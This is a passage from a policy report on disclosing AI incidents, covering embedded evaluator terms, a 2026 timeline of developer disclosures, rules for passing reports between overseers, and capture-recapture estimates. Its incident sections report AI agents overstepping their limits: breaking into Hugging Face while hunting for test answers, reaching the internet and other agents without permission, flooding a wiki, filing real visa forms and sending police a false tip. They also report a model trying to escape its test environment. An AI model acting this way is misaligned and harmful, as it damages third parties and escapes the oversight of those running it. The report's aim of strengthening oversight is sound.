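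Some of these terms are now public. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work that OpenAI did not pay for. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings.

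Under these terms, an evaluator that discovered the supplier break-in could not publish its findings, because the model was unreleased. It could take them to the developer's executives and board committee, who might already know about the break-in.

Apollo's terms, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are a little different. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

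Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights essential to the deal. They make a developer's silence more informative. A developer with bad test results can often stay silent and appear never to have run the test, but when Apollo reports that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, readers at least know the statement exists.

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's new AI safety program falls far short of the "employee level" access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

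Restrictions on publication would matter less if evaluators could speak to governments in private. The terms that Transluce has published don't mention any right to do so. An ordinary confidentiality agreement treats a government agency like any other outsider, except when the law compels disclosure. An agency with subpoena power, such as a prosecutor's office, can therefore usually get an evaluator's findings. A testing institute without that power needs the developer's consent, even if its only aim is to learn.

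Federal law makes two narrow exceptions. An SEC rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can't hold a person liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. Both protect individuals, so an evaluator's employee could use them, but neither covers a report that a model is dangerous unless the employee also suspects a violation of law.

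An evaluator with a clear right to talk might still stay silent. Its access usually depends on the developer's goodwill, and if the developer learns that it has gone to the government, the developer can choose another evaluator next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that would keep companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and they want regulators to receive full, unredacted reports in some cases. They and Bommasani and colleagues also call for safe harbors for evaluators who work in good faith.

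Developers can fairly object that an evaluator free to report anything to anyone could spread confidential information, and they may show it less as a result. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), and a government could accept a short delay for flaws that aren't urgent. A contract could also list the findings an evaluator must report, such as an escape from a test environment, and name the agency that receives them, so that the developer knows the terms before it shares its logs.

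Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. The auditors will give the government a second source of information only if their contracts let them pass on what they find.

### Writing less down

Strong outside channels may give a company a reason to keep fewer logs and show them to fewer people, because any employee could send a log to the attorney general. In the example at the start of this section, ten employees knew about the blocked attempts. If the developer had told only three, the overall chance of discovery would be about 10 percent instead of 22, and the developer's expected loss from silence would fall from about 11 to about 5. Its engineers would also be less likely to learn from the attempts, which would harm safety as well as oversight.

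Business groups make a related complaint about the False Claims Act. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) argues that letting employees sue without first reporting internally undermines companies' compliance programs. The institute is part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members face these suits. It proposes limiting the reward to 10 percent of the recovery for anyone who doesn't report internally first. It also objects that an employee's suit can continue after the company has disclosed the same facts to the government. A developer gains less from voluntary disclosure if an employee can still sue over what it disclosed.

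The evidence on whistleblowers gives little support to the objection about records, though none of the studies tested it. If companies had responded to the state laws Lee studied by keeping worse records, their auditors would probably have found the work harder and charged more, but audit fees fell. In Stubben and Welch's data, the companies whose employees put the most complaints in writing had fewer lawsuits, so written records of problems don't seem to have made companies worse off on average.

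But accounting differs from AI testing because the law requires public companies to keep accurate books. A company can't easily protect itself from whistleblowers by not recording its sales. Far fewer rules govern what an AI developer must record about a test on its own network, and the federal request for tamper-resistant logs is voluntary. Until a law requires such logs, the developers with the most to fear from whistleblowers can decide how much their employees are able to see.

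## What AI developers disclosed in 2026

Between July 21 and October 9, 2026, AI developers made at least nine public announcements about models that had acted on other people's computer systems in ways nobody intended. They had rarely announced such incidents before. These announcements are the best evidence we have of what developers do when they find an incident, if we can work out which incidents they would have announced even if nobody else had known about them.

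### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed in an August technical report that, in late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, told its supplier about a flaw the next day, and resumed testing the day after that.

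Between July 11 and July 13, AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, though only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own network, and on July 20 it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The two companies compared what they had found and realized they were probably investigating the same break-in. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

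OpenAI might have made the connection without Hugging Face's announcement, because OpenAI's alert on July 19 did not depend on it. But the announcement meant that Hugging Face had already gathered evidence for OpenAI to compare with its own.

The break-in fell below California's reporting threshold. It is less certain whether it had to be reported in the EU. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, but the AI Act may not cover one of the two models involved, an internal research prototype. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product.

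Other AI executives soon demanded more details, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) also had to correct its first statement, published on July 21, which described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". A week later, it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and disclosed that agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident. Such corrections and additions are ordinary, though a prosecutor might not consider them so.

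OpenAI published its full report on August 26. That day METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published their own investigation into the models' behavior. The security company CrowdStrike had checked OpenAI's findings while working for OpenAI's lawyers, so some of its work may be privileged. OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, including METR's technical contact at the company.

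The August report contained much that no outsider could have exposed. It described the warnings in May and June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. But OpenAI published this only after the break-in had become famous, when a few more embarrassing facts may have made little difference to its reputation. An overseer told of the June 27 alert when it happened would have had two weeks' warning. No AI law required OpenAI to report the alert, and the federal practices that cover near misses did not come out until October.

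### Other developers check their logs

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and on July 30 it announced that it had found three real break-ins, according to Fortune (2026). The models had gained access to the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests that involved an outside evaluator. Meta disclosed a case of its own in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

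Anthropic seems to have disclosed its three incidents before anyone else exposed them, so they are a fairly clear case of voluntary disclosure. They also show that a developer can be candid about everything it knows and still miss a lot. At least one of the break-ins happened in June, and Anthropic found it only because a competitor's trouble prompted it to look.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed another case, in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test. Later in August, OpenAI announced that its models had reached the public internet during outside evaluators' tests, including one at AISI. It said AISI had deliberately turned on internet access for that test. A developer can't control whether an overseer learns about an incident in a test the overseer runs itself.

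Members of Congress used these disclosures to ask for more. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter to Anthropic that cited both AISI's findings and Anthropic's own. In a follow-up, the office asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23, a question Anthropic had not answered. The office also pointed out that OpenAI had already published its full technical report. Bommasani and colleagues predicted that one company's openness would put pressure on others by making the gaps in their disclosures easier to see. By then, Anthropic had agreed to work with METR on an independent review.

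### The wiki incident and the September reports

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public about what it now calls the "wiki incident".

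*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Reuters also reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If so, OpenAI was keeping quiet about the wiki around the time it published a long and fairly candid report on Hugging Face.

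OpenAI explained that the industry had no standards for reporting such events. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" and promising a framework within weeks. The company also said it was working with dozens of regulators around the world. The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit the EU code's categories. If OpenAI filed no formal report, that may be why, but it didn't need an industry standard to tell the wiki's owner what happened.

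On September 9, outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). OpenAI also released six more reports that month on behavior it called "unexpected or concerning" (quoted in CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). Later in September, Australian officials disclosed the June breach of a government health database.

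On September 25 OpenAI announced that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, but had seen only public information. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the evaluator Transluce had independently found data about some of this activity and taken it to OpenAI. Transluce also said that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. We can't tell how much OpenAI would have announced without Transluce.

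Developers also disagreed with outsiders about whether they had disclosed enough about dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to publish assessments that its own safety framework promised, including one on losing control of its models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company had announced that its new Astra model reached the highest level on its scale of hacking ability. Announcing this also advertises the model, so it is probably easier than admitting that the company might lose control of it.

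### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model filled out the real form on a State Department website, according to Hoefer. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department did not process any of them. Anthropic found the problem in late September and told the department on October 8.

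The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from another Anthropic model, which was practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it wrote on the department's page for unsolved murders that it might have information about a case. The department treated the tip as spam and never sent it to homicide detectives. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic admitted that its instructions had not forbidden the model to submit forms.

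The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the tip and Anthropic's call, 72 passed before the company noticed and 9 afterward. Those 9 days would have met California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one, if either law had covered the event. Philadelphia could have heard from Anthropic about a week sooner under a shorter deadline that starts at discovery, and more than two months sooner with better monitoring.

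Anthropic told the White House on October 9 and published a report that evening. The report left out the organizations' names, at the request of some of them, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). By then a State Department official had described the visa applications to Axios. The police had also issued a statement that mentioned Anthropic's plan to publish that day, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). So within two days, what Anthropic told two government bodies had reached the press in more detail than the company gave the public.

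The White House responded by demanding that developers report incidents immediately. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson helps lead the White House task force, and the FTC sent document demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14. Anthropic had published its own account five days earlier, so the FTC did not need another overseer to pass on the report, although it looks as if one did. OpenAI received a demand even though it had no part in Anthropic's report.

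### The dates side by side

| Episode | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Whom the developer told first | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19; made the connection July 20 | Hugging Face, July 20 | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 |
| Anthropic models break into three organizations' systems | At least one in June | During a review in late July | Unclear | Anthropic, July 30 |
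| Mythos 5 agents target real people in a UK government test | By early August | Unclear | AISI ran the test | AISI, August 4 |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before the news broke, according to Reuters | Unclear | Researchers and Reuters, early September |
| OpenAI agents breach an Australian health database | June | Unclear | Australian government, almost three months later | Australian officials, September |
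| OpenAI agents use SEC and Census sites | Unclear | During a review after July | Unclear | OpenAI, September 25, with Transluce adding more |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August | Late September | State Department, October 8 | An official and Anthropic, October 9 |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | Philadelphia police, October 7 | Police and Anthropic, October 9 |

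No American AI law clearly required a developer to report any of these events, though privacy or breach notification laws might apply in some cases, such as the Australian one. Nearly all of these reports were therefore legally voluntary, a category that includes confirming what a newspaper has just printed as well as revealing something nobody else knows.

### What was already known

Of about nine announcements, only Anthropic's in July and its larger one in October look clearly unforced. Philadelphia's police and the State Department spoke to the press before Anthropic did in October, but they apparently knew only because Anthropic had told them. Meta's announcement may also have been unforced.

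OpenAI's statement of July 21 and its confirmation of the wiki incident came after other people had made the events public. Outside evaluators already knew about the incidents in their own tests. The August report on Hugging Face, the six September reports and the announcement about government websites are harder to classify, because OpenAI was adding facts of its own while outsiders were looking closely at everything its agents had done.

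Anthropic may be the more candid company, but this comparison is unfair to OpenAI. Researchers were searching the web for traces of OpenAI's agents, so they had a good chance of exposing an incident before the company had finished investigating it. Anthropic's agents may have attracted less of this attention, which would have given the company more time to come forward first. The comparison also includes only incidents that somebody has disclosed, so a company that successfully hid every minor incident would look blameless.

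### Too many possible causes

Disclosure rose in the second half of 2026. Several possible causes of the rise happened at the same time, and sharing among overseers is one of the weaker candidates because most of it came too late. The federal practices and the December memo came after all nine announcements, and the US-China channel dates only from September. California's law, which lets officials pass on reports, had been in force for more than six months before OpenAI's first announcement. Companies may have disclosed more because they expected sharing to increase, but nobody has shown that they did.

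Publicity fits the dates of these disclosures better than information sharing among overseers does. Hugging Face posted before OpenAI, and OpenAI's post led to Anthropic's review. Political pressure was also growing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the July incidents came to light after weeks of debate about how the government should respond to AI models that can find security flaws. In August, former officials warned that AI agents might intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

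By September 12, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for AI development to slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). A company that wants a slowdown has some reason to publicize incidents involving its models, because each one supports its case.

There were probably also more incidents to disclose. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes from recent months. Even if developers had publicly described 100 of these, that would be less than 1 percent. But most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave, so a low percentage doesn't mean that developers were hiding serious incidents.

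The total depends heavily on what is counted. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, about 700 times the rate of real break-ins that Anthropic found in its July review. Anthropic had designed those tests to make escaping the only way to finish the task, so an overseer would learn very little by combining the two figures.

Developers were also searching harder. OpenAI went back through millions of old runs, and Anthropic's October disclosures concerned events up to five months old. In the earlier formula, the share of incidents that developers report is the share they notice multiplied by the share of noticed incidents they disclose. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents every three months. At first it notices 5 and discloses 4. Then it searches its logs properly, notices 60 and discloses 12. Its disclosures have tripled, but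 the share of known incidents it discloses has fallen from 80 percent to 20 percent.

### What each hypothesis can claim

Supporters of information sharing can point to how quickly OpenAI made disclosures once others had evidence. It announced its role at Hugging Face one day after the two companies compared findings. It reportedly did not disclose the wiki incident for weeks, then confirmed it within a day of the researchers' report. Both cases suggest that a developer discloses sooner when others may also know what happened.

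But a victim, researchers and journalists supplied that evidence. The cases support the general idea that a risk of exposure encourages disclosure, but they don't show that overseers would add much to that risk by pooling their reports. The Hugging Face and wiki cases also left visible traces on other people's systems. Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the warnings of May and June, and OpenAI disclosed them only as part of a much bigger story.

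No developer seems to have said publicly that it withheld an incident because one agency might pass the report to another. People who worry about a chilling effect can cite the silence over the wiki and the thousands of episodes that remain private, since fear of what overseers would do with a report could explain both. But a company might also stay quiet because it was embarrassed, had not finished investigating, or thought the event too minor to mention. OpenAI has complained about missing standards, which could also explain the silence, though that explanation is self-serving.

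Anthropic's October disclosures are the hardest case for the chilling effect to explain. Anthropic told a city police force, the State Department and the White House within three days, although it had by then seen how much criticism OpenAI was getting. The police had filed the tip as spam and the State Department had ignored the applications, so the chance that either would trace them to Anthropic was probably small. A company that only compared expected penalties, like the developer in the two-overseer model, would probably have said nothing.

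Anthropic may have had reasons for disclosing that have nothing to do with how overseers share reports. Researchers kept finding traces of OpenAI's agents, so Anthropic may have thought they would find traces of its own agents too. Its chief executive signed the White House accord on September 29, the day after the company discovered the false tip. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made hiding known problems legally risky. Or its managers may have thought that the police and the State Department ought to know.

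The response to Anthropic could still discourage other developers from disclosing incidents. The White House called the incidents "fraudulent" use of government systems, officials gave details to the press, and the FTC demanded documents. If this response has discouraged developers, voluntary disclosures should have become rarer after October. But the White House also demanded immediate reports, which pushes developers to disclose more. Either a rise or a fall in disclosures since then would therefore be hard to interpret.

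A more basic problem with using these events as a test is that the developers made their announcements publicly, so overseers had no need to share them. A chilling effect from onward sharing would show up in confidential reports, and the public doesn't know how many of those the developers sent. Measuring the effect would require a list of the incidents each developer found, including those it never reported, with the date it found each one and whether anyone outside the company already knew. Only the developers could draw up that list at the moment. With it, someone could compare how many incidents each developer reported before and after overseers began to share, counting only those that nobody outside the company knew about.

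## How a report to one overseer should travel

Different people need different parts of a report on the supplier break-in. The supplier needs to know which password to change. Other developers need to know that models search old files for passwords. A prosecutor may want to know who left the password in the file and why nobody read the logs for a week. If the developer puts all this in one document, anyone who gets the urgent facts also gets the incriminating ones, which gives the developer a reason to send nothing. It would be safer to divide the report before anyone passes it on.

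### Three parts of a report

The *warning* contains only the facts people need to stop harm: which systems the model entered, how it got in, whether it is still active and how to shut it out. It should reach the victim and a security agency within a day. The agency can then alert other companies with the same weakness, usually without naming the developer.

The *lessons* explain how the model behaved, which safeguards failed and what would have stopped it. A testing institute needs enough detail to reproduce the failure, but it can wait a few weeks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at the European Commission, which asks in its templates for the likely cause at first and the root cause in the final report.

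The *fault record* shows who knew what, when, and what they decided. The developer should keep this part rather than send it, so that the overseer can't leak it. A regulator could still demand it using its ordinary powers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* similarly distinguishes the evidence a company should log from the information it should disclose. It also warns that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices a slow attack. A developer that reports an incident should therefore have to keep the relevant logs for longer, perhaps two years. It could also give the overseer a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered them.

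| Part | Who receives it | When | In what form | For what use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Victim, security agency, others with the same weakness | Within 24 hours | One page; only the victim and the agency see the developer's name | Stopping and repairing harm |
| Lessons | Testing institute, then other developers, then the public | First version within 15 days, final version within 60 | Named for the institute, de-identified for developers, totals for the public | Research, testing and better safeguards |
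| Fault record | Stays with the developer unless a regulator demands it or a trigger applies | Developer preserves it from the first day | Original logs and messages | Enforcement |

The deadlines are illustrative, though Abraham and colleagues suggest a similar range for mandatory reports, from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

Some facts belong in more than one part. An engineer's note that "the admin password has been in that file since March" is useful to the supplier and other developers, but it also suggests negligence. One workable rule is to put a fact in the lessons if another developer would need it to avoid the same failure, and to leave out names and dates. The lessons could then include, without identifying anyone, that staff saw an alert and dismissed it, which may be the most useful fact in the report. That would still embarrass the developer,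 so the lessons also need a limit on how they can be used.

Even public totals can reveal that someone filed a report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends broad categories that each contain enough reports to hide any one of them, but it warns that people who know the publication rules could exploit them. For example, if an overseer publishes a category once it has three reports, a competitor could file two fake ones and see whether the category appears. The overseer would have to check reports before counting them.

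### Giving different recipients different detail

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes the best-known version of this idea for AI. It divides information by subject. Only governments would learn how a developer trains its models and what it plans to train next. Governments, other developers and independent experts would learn about risks, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A developer could also send evidence of a dangerous capability to only some agencies.

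Under the plan, government bodies that can keep information secure would get potentially damaging reports with the developer's name, while other developers and experts could get them without it. Only developers that contribute would receive anything. To make that commitment more credible, developers could each pay a sum upfront and get it back in installments as long as they took part in good faith.

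Kolt and colleagues concede that their categories overlap, since a technique for controlling a model can also reveal what the model can do. The lack of a separate category for fault is a bigger problem for onward sharing. Their information on safeguards includes cases where a company's procedures failed or where it never adopted them, and competitors and outside experts would receive this information along with governments. Removing the developer's name would protect it only if readers could not guess who it was. Kolt and colleagues recommend a safe harbor from liability, but leaving the account of who was to blame out of the shared material would protect developers further.

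### Who should pass the parts on

A developer may not know which agency can use its warning. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a *coordinator*, a single government office that would receive reports of dangerous capabilities, sort them and pass the important ones to the agencies and companies able to act, called "defenders". The proposal borrows from computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw often tells the maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before the public learns of it.

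In one of the proposal's scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator sends the report to CISA, which confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies then help the developer find and patch the flaws, so a hostile country that has a similar model a year later achieves little with it. In another scenario, academic researchers find that a biological design tool can produce dangerous pathogens that DNA suppliers' screening would miss. That report goes to defense and health officials, who work with the suppliers to improve screening. The proposal invented these good outcomes, but the scenarios show that a fixed list of recipients would work badly because different reports need to reach different agencies.

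The coordinator would be fairly cheap. The proposal estimates that about 15 people could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for $8 million, with most early reports coming from five to ten companies. It also lists reasons people might not report. Companies fear that agencies with poor security will leak their secrets, and confirming that a model can work out nuclear secrets might itself be a crime. A safe harbor would therefore have to cover testing as well as reporting.

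For voluntary reports, the government's AI safety institute seems a better place for such an office than the Bureau of Industry and Security, which Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee favor in *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*. The bureau administers export controls and can penalize companies that break them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that companies may worry less about reporting to the institute, because it belongs to NIST, which is not a regulator.

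*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving one agency much more power. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a document arguing that the model does not threaten national security. It would then have 24 hours from discovery to report any event that weakened a claim in that document. The agency would help contain the incident, investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to make the same fix.

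This would ensure that competitors acted on the lessons, which a voluntary scheme can't do. It could also cover near misses, because a blocked escape weakens a claim that the model won't try to escape. But the proposal covers only models released to the public, so it would not apply to the model in the invented case. The agency receiving the report would also have broad powers to investigate, so developers might describe minor events very cautiously.

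### Rules between overseers

Once a second overseer can receive any part of a report, the developer needs to know how that overseer will treat it. The following rules would probably require legislation.

Abraham and colleagues suggest regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. Such a credit is worth little if the next agency can ignore it, so the second agency should honor the credit a developer earned by reporting to the first, counted from the date of the first report. A developer that reports a near miss and fixes the cause should face no penalty for it.

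Before an overseer passes on anything that names a developer, it should tell the developer what it is sending, to whom and why. The developer would have perhaps five working days to correct errors or object, but could not veto the transfer. In an emergency, the overseer could give notice afterward, so the developer would still know where its report had gone.

Three events should lift some of the protection, and each should lift a different part:

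- **Imminent danger** should let an overseer send the warning to anyone who can prevent harm, with the developer's name if necessary. It should not allow anyone to use the report for punishment, or developers would hesitate most when speed mattered most.
- **Concealment**, such as lying in the report or destroying logs, should end the use limit and the credit for that incident. An honest correction to an early report should not count as concealment.
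- **Repeated failure** should reduce the credit if the developer promised a fix, did not make it and had the same incident again.

Removing all the credit after a repeated failure would be a mistake, because it would give the developer a strong reason to hide the second incident. In the two-overseer model, a regulator that charged repeat offenders 40 percent of its penalty would impose $16 million, still less than the $18.5 million a developer expects to lose by staying silent. An official with no part in the enforcement case should decide whether any trigger applies, because the agency seeking the evidence has an interest in the answer.

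Overseers should keep a log of every transfer. Each entry would record the date, the sender, the recipient, the part of the report shared and the reason. Developers could see the entries about their own reports, and an inspector could check the rest. If a regulator claimed it had found the facts independently, the log would show whether it had received the report first. Governments could also publish yearly totals from the log. One criterion in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* is whether governments have published official records of how they received or handled specific AI incidents.

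### One near miss under four policies

We can compare the main options by adding some details to the example of the two escape attempts that the firewall blocked. The model reached the firewall by exploiting a flaw in the software that isolates its tests, and two other developers use the same software. An alert went off after the first attempt, but the engineer on duty dismissed it. The developer is thinking of telling overseer A, a testing institute. Overseer B is a state regulator.

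As before, A has a 3 percent chance of finding the attempts by itself and B has a 1 percent chance. A's penalty is $10 million and B's is $40 million, and A waives its penalty for a developer that reports itself. Under every policy except the first, the overseers pool what they discover on their own.

With *no sharing*, the developer expects to lose $0.7 million by staying silent and $0.4 million by reporting. It reports, though the paperwork alone could deter it. The institute learns about the flaw and the dismissed alert but can't tell anyone. The two other developers keep using the faulty software unless the first developer contacts them or the software's maker.

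With *sharing by consent*, silence costs about $2 million, because either overseer would tell the other what it found, while reporting still costs $0.4 million. The developer would probably let the institute tell the security agency and the software's maker, but it would refuse to let the institute tell B. It also might not want to help its competitors.

A system of this kind exists for people who find flaws in AI products. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that only three let reporters stay anonymous, while eight coordinated with other organizations. The researchers then built a tool that lets someone fill out one form and choose which developers, agencies and databases receive it, and by default the tool doesn't keep a copy. Its users will often be outsiders, who have less to lose than a developer reporting on itself.

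With *use limits*, the institute doesn't need the developer's consent, so it sends the warning to the security agency, the software's maker and the two other developers the same day. B can read the lessons, including that someone dismissed an alert, but can't use the report or anything derived from it to punish the developer. If the limit works, the expected losses are the same as under consent.

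With *full sharing* and no credit from B, reporting the flaw would cost the developer $40 million, while staying silent would still cost about $2 million. The developer therefore stays silent, and nobody learns about the flaw.

| Policy | Expected loss if silent | Expected loss if it reports | Who gets the warning | What B learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $0.7 million | $0.4 million | Institute only | Nothing |
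| Sharing by consent | $2 million | $0.4 million | Institute and whomever the developer approves | Nothing, unless the developer agrees |
| Sharing with use limits | $2 million | $0.4 million | Institute, security agency, software's maker, other developers | The lessons, but it can't punish based on them |
| Full sharing | $2 million | $40 million | Nobody, because the developer stays silent | Nothing |

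Use limits get the warning to the most people, but for an event this well hidden, they work only if they are very reliable. If there is even a 4 percent chance that the limit will fail and B will impose its full penalty, the developer does better by staying silent. For the supplier break-in, which overseers are much more likely to discover, that chance could reach 40 percent before silence became the better choice.

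The best arrangement is therefore a mixture. The institute should share the warning automatically, because a developer's refusal to consent should not leave its competitors exposed. It should share the lessons under a broad use limit, and for near misses it should withhold the developer's name from B unless the developer agrees. This weakens B, which would learn that an engineer dismissed an alert but not which developer the engineer worked for. Only the institute would know if the same developer kept dismissing alerts, so the trigger for repeated failure is essential.

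### Introducing sharing in stages

Nobody knows whether these rules would keep developers candid, so governments should introduce them in a way that lets them measure the effect. Agencies could start sharing at different times, ideally in random order, so that governments can compare those that have started with those still waiting. If every agency started on the same day, it would be hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of everything else that changed that year.

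For example, say that two groups of agencies each receive 20 reports in the first half of a year. The first group then begins to share and receives 16 in the second half. The other group, which hasn't started sharing, receives 26, perhaps because models have become more capable. Without sharing, the first group would presumably have received 26 too, so sharing reduced its reports by about 38 percent, rather than the 20 percent that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

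That figure could also be wrong if developers switched agencies. Perhaps each group would have received 22 reports, but developers moved four from the first group to the second and withheld two altogether. Then only the two withheld reports were lost, about 9 percent of what the first group would have received. Governments could stagger the change by developer or by type of incident, so that developers could not avoid it by switching agencies. But there are only a handful of leading developers, so one company's bad year could distort the results.

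Developers may also react before the rules change. They may hurry to report while the old rules last, or hold back because they expect an agency to share its old files later. A promise to keep old reports under the old rules would give them less reason to hold back.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Even a well-designed comparison of reports can't show how many incidents developers hid. One way to estimate the number is *capture-recapture*, which biologists use to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see what share of the next catch is marked.

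Suppose developers report 40 incidents themselves. Victims, researchers and evaluators find 30, of which 12 are among those the developers reported. So developers reported 12 of the 30 incidents that other people found, or 40 percent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 40 reports are 40 percent of the total:

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two sources together contain 58 different incidents, so an estimated 42 remain unknown to everyone except, perhaps, the developers.

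With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula that corrects for small samples and gives a range for the likely error. For these figures, it gives a total of about 97, with a range of 65 to 129. Analysts also have to recognize when two records describe the same event. If they match only 10 of the 12, the simple estimate rises from 100 to 120. Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no agreed rule for when one AI incident ends and another begins, which makes matching harder.

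The method also assumes that getting into one source doesn't make an incident more or less likely to get into the other. Sharing between overseers breaks this assumption. Imagine that an evaluator receives some of the developers' reports, follows them up and records six more of those incidents as its own findings. Other people have now found 36 incidents, 18 of which the developers also reported:

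40 × 36 ÷ 18 = 80

The estimated total has fallen from 100 to 80, so the share that developers appear to report has risen from 40 to 50 percent. Sharing looks like a success even though developers are no more candid than before. The same thing happens if a developer reports an incident only because it hears that a researcher has found it.

Sharing can also raise the estimate. If the evaluator skips six incidents because developers have already reported them, other people find only 24, with an overlap of six, and the estimated total rises to 160.

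Public health researchers often run into this problem. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study of deaths at work, explains that when the police and the labor inspectorate know about a death, the doctor who writes the death certificate probably does too. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because with only two, researchers can't tell whether the sources depend on each other.

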